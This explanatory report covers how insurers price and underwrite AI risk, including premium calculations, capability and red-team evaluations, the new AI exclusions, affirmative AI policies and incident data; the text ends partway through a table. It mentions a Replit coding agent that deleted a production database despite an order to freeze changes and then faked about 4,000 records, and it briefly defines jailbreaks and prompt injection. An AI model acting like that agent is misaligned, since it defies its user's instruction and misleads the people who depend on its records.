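# How insurers use AI capability and safety evaluations

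## What does an insurer need to know before it can price a risk?

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause, such as when a chatbot promises a customer a refund that its owner never offered, or a coding agent deletes a company's database. A handful of insurers now sell it as a separate product, while others have begun to exclude AI losses from their ordinary business policies. Insurers normally price a policy from past claims, but there are few for AI, so some use tests of the AI system instead. The companies that build the most capable models also run tests, mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. A test is useful for this only if its result helps estimate one of the few numbers used to calculate the premium.

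### From losses to a premium

Those numbers are frequency, severity and exposure. Frequency is how often losses occur per unit of exposure. Severity is how much a loss costs when it occurs. Exposure is the amount of insured activity, such as miles driven or tasks an AI agent performs. Their product is the expected loss:

expected loss = frequency × severity × exposure

In *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for trainee actuaries, Anderson and Brown (2005) give the example of a car owner who has a 20% chance of one accident in a year and no chance of two. Half of all accidents cost 500 to repair (the note gives no currency), 40% cost 5,000, and the remaining 10% destroy the car, at a cost of 15,000. The average accident therefore costs 3,750. Multiplying this by the frequency of 0.2 accidents per car per year and the exposure of one car for one year gives an expected loss of 750.

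An insurer could not charge just 750 for long, because it must also pay salaries and earn a profit. Anderson and Brown add 30% for expenses and for claims beyond the expected amount, which brings the premium to 975. Part of this margin pays for capital, the money an insurer holds against bad years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says regulators typically require enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains a certification standard. That affiliation matters more for the paper's market forecasts than for this definition.) For 100 of these cars, a year that bad would bring claims of nearly 150,000, against 97,500 in premiums. Whoever supplies the missing 50,000 or so will expect a return, which at 10% a year adds about 50 per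 car. The wider the range of possible losses, the more capital the insurer needs, so two risks with the same expected loss can have very different prices.

Drivers pay 975 to insure against an average loss of 750 because their actual loss in a given year can be far from average. Most lose nothing and a few lose 15,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes stray from their average, is 2,442 for a single car, more than three times the expected loss. Insurance is possible largely because of pooling, which combines many drivers' risks so that years without losses for some offset losses for others. For 100 cars together, expected claims are 75,000 and the standard deviation is 24,418, or about a third of the expected claims. When losses are independent, expected claims grow in proportion to the number of policies, *n*, while the standard deviation grows only with √*n*, so the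 ratio between them shrinks as 1/√*n*. With 10,000 cars it would be about 3%.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent. If all 100 cars either crashed together, with the same damage, or did not crash at all, the standard deviation would be about 244,000, and the insurer would face as much risk relative to its premiums with 100 policies as with one. Anderson and Brown note that an insurer would not cover all the shops in a single area against fire, because a fire in one could spread to the rest. AI raises the same concern because many businesses run on the same few models.

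Insurers also use the contract to change how much risk they take on. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. A deductible of 500 on the car policy cuts the expected claim payment from 750 to 650 and halves the number of claims, because small repairs no longer lead to claims. A policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. Capping payments at 12,500 lowers the expected payment only a little further, to 610, but the limit is the only part of severity that an insurer can set without data, which makes it very useful for a new technology. The insurer can also buy reinsurance, which means paying another insurer to take on part of its losses.

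An insurer also needs to know who is likely to buy cover and how having it will affect their behaviour. Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Suppose half the car owners have a 10% chance of an accident and half have a 30% chance. The average expected loss is still 750, but it is 375 for the careful drivers and 1,125 for the reckless ones. If the insurer charges everybody a premium of 975, many careful drivers will stay away, leaving it with mostly reckless drivers, whose expected losses exceed the premium. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people with a say in their companies' insurance. Interest in AI cover tended to be higher at firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious AI failure. This is only a hint of adverse selection, because heavy users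 have more exposure anyway, and a premium that rose with usage would account for that part. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. A deductible partly remedies this by making the policyholder pay some of the loss.

The car example gives the probabilities, but a working actuary has to estimate them from past claims. Anderson and Brown stress that the data should be plentiful and come from a group much like the one seeking cover, and that the risk should not have changed fundamentally since the data were collected. Data on AI meet all three conditions poorly. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. The technology also changes quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task a coding agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every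 four months, so an underwriter may learn very little about the product now on sale from a claim made two years ago. Trout and colleagues propose filling part of the gap with test results.

### Who buys the cover, and for which losses

Three kinds of company might want AI insurance. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose models. Other companies build products on those models, such as Cursor's coding assistant and Harvey's tools for lawyers. Deployers, such as banks, hospital groups and law firms, use AI in their own work. The roles can overlap, for instance when a bank builds its own agent on a frontier model.

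All of them can suffer losses of their own, which insurers call first-party losses, and can also owe money to somebody else, which is liability. Trout and colleagues list examples of AI failures that show the difference. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records. That is a first-party loss for the business that relied on the database. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount, which is a liability. A single failure can easily produce both. The owner of a deleted database may sue the company that made the agent, and that company may blame the developer of the underlying model.

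The information an underwriter needs depends on the buyer. For a deployer, the underwriter needs to know how one product behaves in one setting, where the safeguards can matter as much as the model. Trout and colleagues imagine two voice agents that handle financial advice for customers and look alike on an application form. Only one has robust output filters and human oversight, so the remaining risks are very different. A frontier developer's liabilities arise from every use of its model and from how it made the model. According to EconoFact, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over training data, a loss that no test of a customer's chatbot would have helped predict. An insurer can also hope to spread its risk across thousands of deployers, but there are only a few frontier developers.

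### Tests of AI systems

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do, so testers may give the model software tools and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes capability evaluations for especially dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations for decisions about releasing models.

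A performance evaluation measures how often a deployed system fails under the conditions it will meet. It covers the whole product, including the instructions, filters and human checks around the model. Evaluators might ask an airline's chatbot several thousand ordinary customer questions and count the false answers, or check whether its accuracy drops over a long conversation. The result is a failure rate per task, which is at least the same kind of quantity as the frequency in a premium calculation.

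Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses and learn how bad a failure can be. A red team might try to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules (jailbreaking) or hide hostile instructions in a web page that an agent will read (prompt injection). Trout and colleagues compare it to penetration testing, in which a company authorises experts to attack its own computer systems. They think it helps insurers mainly to estimate severity, because it can uncover the most sensitive data a system will leak or the largest payment it will wrongly make. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the results can change with the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and that finding no weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

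A release gate is a developer's rule that makes a model's release, or the safeguards it must have, depend on evaluation results. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic substantially revised that policy in February 2026. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework after determining that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, according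 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### An earlier case: Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have relied on product testing before, when electricity was unfamiliar. In 1892 the fire insurers of the World's Columbian Exposition, due to open in Chicago the next year, considered refusing to insure it. The builders were running miles of wire through the site, some of it close to flammable walls of jute and plaster, and nobody had experience of electrified buildings on that scale. Local underwriters' associations sent for William Henry Merrill, a young engineer and electrical inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers went on to write the policies at least partly because of his inspections.

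In 1894 Merrill set up a testing bureau above a Chicago fire patrol station. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he had $350 worth of equipment and modest support from two regional organisations of fire underwriters. Trout and colleagues write that insurers founded the bureau. That is a fair simplification, but the idea was Merrill's, his employers in Boston had already turned it down, and some makers of electrical equipment also backed it.

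The bureau's first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper said to be both fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but rejected the other claim. Work by the laboratory and other fire-prevention experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It did resist fire there, but it also proved deadly to people who inhaled it, a hazard that a fire test could not have revealed.

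The bureau became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 and introduced its label in 1906. To earn the label, a manufacturer submitted samples, which engineers tested under harsh conditions to find the point of failure. Inspectors then kept visiting the factory to check that later goods matched the samples. Around 1916, a test took a month on average and about half of the products passed. The laboratory sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. A year later, it separated financially from the fire underwriters' national board and relied on fees from manufacturers, who paid whether or not their products passed.

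The label meant that a type of switch or electric iron had met a minimum standard. It gave underwriters no figure for frequency or severity, but it was still useful. Trout and colleagues describe the mark as a *de facto* test of insurability, and electrical codes eventually required certain products to be certified by approved bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. Trout and colleagues concede that the comparison with AI is imperfect. An electric iron stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a company can change the model behind an AI agent, or the work it gives the agent, several times within a one-year policy. They think standards for AI agents will need revising far more often than electrical standards did.

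## Which AI losses can be insured today, and which are excluded?

Most businesses that have any insurance against AI losses have it through policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude those losses, which is known as silent cover. During 2026, some insurers began to cover AI losses explicitly, but many more sought permission to exclude them.

### Silent cover

Which policy might pay depends mostly on what the claimant alleges. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, cyber insurance is for now the most stable source of cover, because many insurers treat deepfake fraud or an AI-assisted break-in as a variation on attacks they already insure. It fits less well when the AI gave a harmful answer without any attack. A software company would then turn to its technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which covers claims that a technology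 product or service failed. A rejected job applicant's claim that a screening tool was biased would fall under employment practices insurance, and a shareholder suit over exaggerated statements about AI would fall under directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. General liability, the basic policy for most businesses, covers bodily injury, damage to other people's property, and some harms from publishing, such as defamation.

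An insurer with silent cover carries a risk it has not charged for. AI may be making claims more frequent or more severe, while premiums still reflect the years before it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites this conclusion in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), along with an estimate from a July report by AIUC and co-authors that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if that estimate alarms insurers. Silent cover also causes problems for buyers. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out that a business may rely on cover that its insurer later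 disputes, or never claim for a loss that its policy would have paid.

Insurers have had this problem before with "silent cyber", meaning cyber risk that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world, and some of the largest losses fell on property policies that had not been written with malware in mind. The drug maker Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, lost on appeal in 2023, and settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates back specialist insurance, told its syndicates to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. Many insurers want to settle the wording for AI before a loss of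 that size occurs.

### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many US insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional endorsements, or amendments to a policy, that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers could attach them from January 2026. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from a trade association of insurance agents, describes three versions:

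- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, invasion of privacy and some intellectual property claims.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so an injured customer could still claim.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed operations, which means harm from goods already sold or work already finished.

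The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. To be excluded, a loss need only "arise out of" such a system. A builder who uses AI for only one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). The exclusion applies whether the business built or bought the tool, and even incidental use may be enough, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*. However, the forms can remove only cover that a general liability policy already provides, and such policies seldom cover purely financial losses. The refund that Air Canada's chatbot invented would probably not have been covered even without the exclusion.

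US insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators, and these filings are the best public evidence of how far AI exclusions have spread. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force. The count is of filing records rather than policies, and an insurer that files one form in 30 states creates at least 30 records. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the count, but its headline mistakes the records for commercial general liability (CGL) policies. The article also lists W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April, and CSIS puts the total at more than 60 insurance groups.

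Regulators have rarely objected. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites reporting by The Information that they approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports that Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found an approval rate of about 41% between January and late April, but a rejection rate below 1%. The approval rates probably differ because some filings were still pending, and the two counts may also cover different insurers. Regulators' reasons for rejecting forms included overly broad language and a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI.

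An insurer can also get a form approved and then not use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The number of businesses that have lost cover is therefore unknown, and will probably remain so until more annual policies come up for renewal.

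Some insurers have gone further with their own wording. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, which insure against claims of bad management and bad professional work. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. Because the exclusion covers alleged use, CSIS observes, a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentions AI in a complaint, whether or not AI had anything to do with the harm. Other insurers cover AI losses but pay only up to a small fraction of the policy limit. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in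 Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### What a business can buy

Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly includes AI losses. Many of its sellers are managing general agents, which design, price and sell policies while established insurers fund the claims. The table gives the main standalone products. Its details come mostly from CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The limits for the Armilla and Testudo policies come from announcements by Armilla AI (2026) and Atrium, one of Testudo's backers.

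| Seller and launch | Intended buyer | Losses covered | Limit per buyer | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure, 2018 | Companies that guarantee an AI system's performance to customers | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Varies, with a limit on each guarantee | Munich Re |
| Armilla, April 2025 | Businesses that use generative AI and agents | Underperformance, false outputs, regulatory violations | $25 million | Chaucer and Axis Capital, through Lloyd's |
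| AIUC, July 2025 | Companies with AI agents, such as the voice company ElevenLabs | Agents' false outputs, data leaks, intellectual property infringement | $50 million | Insurer not named |
| Testudo, January 2026 | Medium-sized and large businesses that use other companies' generative AI | Claims by others for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, infringement or disclosed data | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |

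Unlike the other products, Munich Re's pays out based on a measured failure rate, so nobody has to sue. For example, a vendor might promise lenders that its mortgage-screening tool will stay below a certain error rate. If the tool does worse, the vendor owes its customers compensation, and Munich Re covers it. Without an arrangement like this, a business that buys an AI tool largely bears the loss itself if the tool doesn't do what the seller promised, according to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*.

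Insurers have only recently begun to offer products aimed at smaller firms. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. In November, the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a standalone policy for liability from AI agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) links that policy to the spread of the ISO exclusions. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that the San Francisco startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and put its own money behind the remaining risk. That is very little money for paying large claims, unless an established insurer also covers them.

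Other insurers have added AI to policies they already sell. CFC added explicit AI wording to seven product lines in June 2026 and to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Beazley's cyber policies now expressly cover allegations that a customer's use of AI broke regulations, as well as income lost when the customer has to shut down an AI system (Business Quarter, 2026, *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures*). Coalition sells an endorsement that pays for the response to a deepfake, but it doesn't necessarily cover money a deceived employee sends to a fraudster. Coverage for that loss may still depend on the wording of a separate crime policy.

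A buyer still needs a product that fits its place in the supply chain. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo, by contrast, insures businesses that build vendors' AI into their operations, and it excluded developers when it announced the product. CSIS says that most of the specialist market does not cover users of other companies' models. That seems too pessimistic about the products aimed at deployers, though a small business had almost nothing to choose from before 2026.

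Rosanes reported that, as of August, no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed by the buyer's state) was available to replace the coverage that the ISO forms remove. Several AI policies come instead from the less regulated surplus lines market, where buyers have weaker protection if the insurer fails. The limits are also low. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 30 times the largest limit in the table.

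### A map of 55 threats

A buyer cannot tell from a product's name and limits whether it insures a particular failure. To investigate this, Leung and colleagues listed 55 AI threats, from false outputs to stolen data, and checked each against 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative AI products, six existing kinds of policy such as cyber and D&O, and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded, or without a public position. They resolved disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code if doubt remained.

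About two-thirds of the combinations had no public position, often because the policy had nothing to do with the threat. Among the other 461, the coders marked 53% as affirmative, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. They then sorted the threats into four tiers:

- **Affirmatively insured.** Several products claim to cover false outputs, intellectual property infringement, leaks of sensitive information, bias, and model drift (the decline in accuracy as real-world data move away from the training data).
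- **Silent.** Cover is uncertain for "shadow AI", which means employees' use of unapproved tools, and for attacks that run up a victim's computing bill.
- **Actively excluded.** Berkley's D&O and E&O exclusion alone removes 39 of the 55 threats. Some insurers of architects and engineers also exclude AI-generated drawings and specifications.
- **Outside conventional insurance.** This tier holds three quite different problems. An agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out is open to data theft by design, so its owner should fix the design before looking for insurance. A company that knowingly lies about its AI is committing an intentional act, which insurers have never wanted to cover. The failure of one widely used model could cause losses at many policyholders at once, and none of the 26 items covers an insurer's combined losses from that.

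Whether a loss falls in the third tier depends more on insurers' choices than on the nature of the loss. For example, Armilla's policy can cover a false output that Berkley's excludes.

The study's main weakness is that its coders relied on public statements and did not read the contracts. If a product page named "hallucination", they coded it as affirmative, although the policy might set conditions that rule out most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative count an upper bound. The 53% affirmative share also depends on which items they included, since more than half were products designed to cover AI. They coded the ISO forms as excluding just three threats, because they counted only what the published wording directly captures. If they had read those forms as broadly as they read Berkley's, the affirmative share could have fallen below half.

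An analysis adapted from work by the broker Aon compares 14 AI risks with eight standard lines of corporate insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and only 13 as available. These figures are a poor guide to how many losses are uninsured, because a business needs only one policy to cover a loss. Employment practices insurance still covers discrimination by an AI hiring tool, for example, so the employer doesn't need its cyber policy to cover it too. The figures do show how easily a business can hold several policies and still lack the right one.

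### A correction or a retreat?

In a survey that Jia and colleagues reported for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% of buyers expressed a need for cover tailored to AI threats, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for explicit generative AI cover, according to CSIS. But Risk & Insurance reports that actual demand still lags behind the new products because large losses have not yet occurred on any scale.

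Lam, who has a stake in the ISO forms, defends exclusions as a way to keep insurers in the market. He argues that if underwriters could not exclude a risk they do not understand, they might refuse to insure the business at all. An exclusion also makes clear to buyers what is not covered and gives them a reason to look for a policy that is properly priced for the risk. Cyber insurance developed roughly this way, with insurers excluding cyber risks from general policies while a specialist market grew. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI insurance to follow the same path. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

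CSIS sees insurers retreating from AI risks and warns that this could hold back adoption. Many companies will not deal with an uninsured supplier, so an activity that nobody will insure is close to forbidden in practice. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and businesses are adopting AI much faster than that. CSIS attributes the retreat mainly to insurers' inability to see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Its proposed remedies include licensed organisations that would verify AI systems, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the study. The diagnosis is persuasive, but the warning about adoption is a forecast that depends on insurers using their exclusions, which many have so far only filed.

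According to Big “I”, Insuraviews' analysts expect insurers to split AI exclusions into blanket exclusions and exclusions that restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check.

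## What do past AI incidents and claims show about loss frequency and size?

To price explicit AI coverage, an actuary would first look for past claims, but these are hard to find even inside insurance companies. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure because many losses sit within cyber, D&O and liability policies. For example, an insurer that pays for a lawyer's negligent court filing may have no reason to record that a chatbot wrote it. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters of lawyers' professional liability see losses rising as the profession adopts AI. Most of the public evidence comes from news reports and lawsuits.

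### Where the recorded harm falls

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, whose editors merge news reports about the same event into a single entry. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) drew on this database and two others to analyse 1,901 incidents.

These records contain little about the businesses most likely to buy AI insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI rarely appear. This is partly because copyright suits over training data target developers, and deepfakes are often the work of fraudsters nobody can identify. PPC Land reports a similar pattern in an analysis of 1,400 incidents by the software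 company Paligo. Unknown scammers made up 15.1% of the deployers named, followed by OpenAI at 4.6% and Google at 4.2%.

The result also depends on who counts as a deployer. For an incident in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* instead follows the EU's AI Act, under which someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer. Even with written definitions, its two coders agreed less consistently about deployers than about the companies that provided the systems.

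Deployers may have more losses than public reports show. A bank whose chatbot misquotes a fee, for example, can correct the bill without any journalist hearing about it. According to the AI Incident Database, companies are often the best placed to document AI failures, but a record of harm could help somebody sue them.

Lawsuits over AI involve a different mix of harms from recorded incidents. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions on AI with the incident database. Intellectual property accounts for 29% of the opinions, while the nearest incident category accounts for 0.2% of incidents. Discrimination and unequal performance make up 15% of incidents but only about 5% of opinions. An actuary who priced liability cover from incident counts would therefore almost entirely miss intellectual property, one of the main reasons people go to court over AI. Court opinions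 are also incomplete, because many disputes settle before a judge writes one.

AI lawsuits are becoming more common. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. However, Testudo sells cover for such suits, and 2021 was the year before ChatGPT's release, when there was very little generative AI to sue over. CSIS uses Testudo's data to give a more informative figure of 137% growth between 2024 and 2025.

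### Why a count is not a frequency

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = failures per use × number of uses × share of failures recorded

An underwriter wants the first term on the right, but the databases supply only the total on the left. AI companies and their customers know how much they use their systems but seldom publish the figures in a form that anyone could match to the incidents. Nobody knows what share of incidents is recorded, and some failures go unnoticed, such as when an applicant never learns that a screening tool rejected her by mistake. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news automatically, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but neither trend gives a failure rate.

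The incident data also lack the size of losses in dollars. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each incident in the database for 13 kinds of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The ratings help researchers find the worst cases, but insurers cannot convert them into dollars. Many of these amounts are in private settlements.

The record of past incidents gives actuaries only a list of ways to lose money. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a pricing method for AI agents, compared its categories of loss with 10,037 public cyber incidents and found that all but one fitted at least one category. It explicitly does not use these data to estimate how often agents will cause claims, which seems right. Insurers can use such a list to write policy wording or invent stress-test scenarios, neither of which requires data on total exposure.

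*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 public incidents and found that most harmed people other than the system's user. For a deployer, that points towards liability claims rather than damage to its own property. Incident records don't give the frequency of losses, and an insurer cannot infer it from a model's capability. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) examines how past incidents caused harm and argues that capability is an inadequate proxy for it.

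### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether AI incidents grew faster or slower than AI usage between 2023 and 2025. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile. No source gives both incidents and usage, so they built an index for each by averaging several data series, generally scaled so that 2023 equals 1.

The incident index has four series. One counts generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, and another counts lawsuits in a George Washington University collection (173 over the three years, excluding duplicates and cases about other kinds of AI). The other two combine safety disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as content removed, accounts banned and material reported to a US child protection centre.

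The usage index combines five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models. Business spending has double weight to balance the consumer measures.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, growth of roughly 100% and 350% a year. Their ratio was 0.196, so there were about 80% fewer incidents per unit of use. This would not mean fewer claims, because usage grew much faster than the incident rate fell, and total incidents nearly quadrupled. An insurer that charged each customer a flat premium could therefore lose money even though the technology was becoming safer.

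To test the result, Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn. The ratio fell steeply every time, to a 2025 value between 0.112 (without ChatGPT's users) and 0.309 (without the AI Incident Database). They then removed every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. It rose sharply when they removed both the database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' disclosures to measure incidents. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is plausible, since that version of the incident index reached an unrealistic 145.8. But their statement that no pair of sources drives the conclusion is too strong, because the companies' disclosures alone do not support that conclusion.

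One side comparison deserves more attention because it is the only one in which both numbers come from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%, whereas the main index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection may explain some of the difference, because a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

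Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Three annual points cannot establish a trend statistically. The incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that a company stopped and unproven allegations. The usage figures lean towards consumers, although the paper is mainly about agents at work, and token counts are inflated by "reasoning" models that generate a lot of text before answering. The direction of the overall error is uncertain. Counting prevented harms probably makes the improvement look too small, but Trout and colleagues also suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of failures, which would make the improvement look too large. If the share recorded had halved across the whole index, an apparent fall of 80% would really be 61%.

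AIUC, which produced the analysis, benefits from evidence that AI agents are becoming insurable. It is still reasonable to believe that usage has grown faster than reported incidents, but the index gives no absolute rate, so an underwriter could not use the 80% figure to calculate a premium.

### Are single losses getting bigger?

The index also treats a wrong refund and a death as one incident each. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are becoming more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. A few cases show the range:

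| Case | What happened | Sum | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A chatbot invented a refund policy | About C$812 | Tribunal award, with interest and fees |
| Arup | Fraudsters used a deepfake of the engineering firm's finance chief | $25 million | Money transferred |
| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | ChatGPT helped a former beneficiary draft 44 legal motions that cited invented cases | $10.3 million | Demand |
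| Wolf River Electric v. Google | An AI search summary falsely said that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company | At least $110 million | Demand |

The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to the website Insure Your Agent. The Arup figure comes from Ropes & Gray. A crime insurer, rather than an insurer of AI systems, might have to pay for that loss, because the AI did what the criminals wanted.

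The amount a plaintiff demands is a poor guide to the size of a loss. *Who Pays When It Breaks*, a blog post by reddogsecurity, puts Nippon Life's legal costs from the chatbot's filings at about $300,000, so the insurer is asking for more than 30 times what it spent. Wolf River's demand is also a claim about what the company should receive, and an actuary would need to know how much such cases eventually pay.

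The deaths are harder to value. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI, and other families have brought similar cases. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits without disclosing the terms. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI controversies, reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Victims with claims against a bankrupt company may collect much less than a court would award, so even a public payment might understate the harm.

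The largest loss on record will tend to increase as the number of incidents grows, so bigger headline cases do not by themselves show that a typical loss is growing. Suppose one incident in 1,000 costs more than $10 million, and this never changes. In a year with 500 incidents, there is a 39% chance of at least one loss that large. If the number of incidents rises to 1,900, roughly matching the growth in the AIUC index, the chance rises to 85%.

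The kinds of harm have also changed. Few underwriters in 2022 would have expected a chatbot to lead to wrongful death claims, and an agent that can move money or delete files can do more damage than one that only answers questions. Low policy limits protect insurers for now, but to price higher limits, insurers would need to know how likely a large loss is.

### A usable record: Waymo's cars

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems with usable claims data. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) compared liability claims against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with claims against human drivers. Staff from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study. Waymo has an interest in the result, but a company has less control over what counts as an insurance claim than over what goes on its own list of safety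 incidents.

The study covered 25.3 million miles without a human driver. Human Progress quotes the results:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
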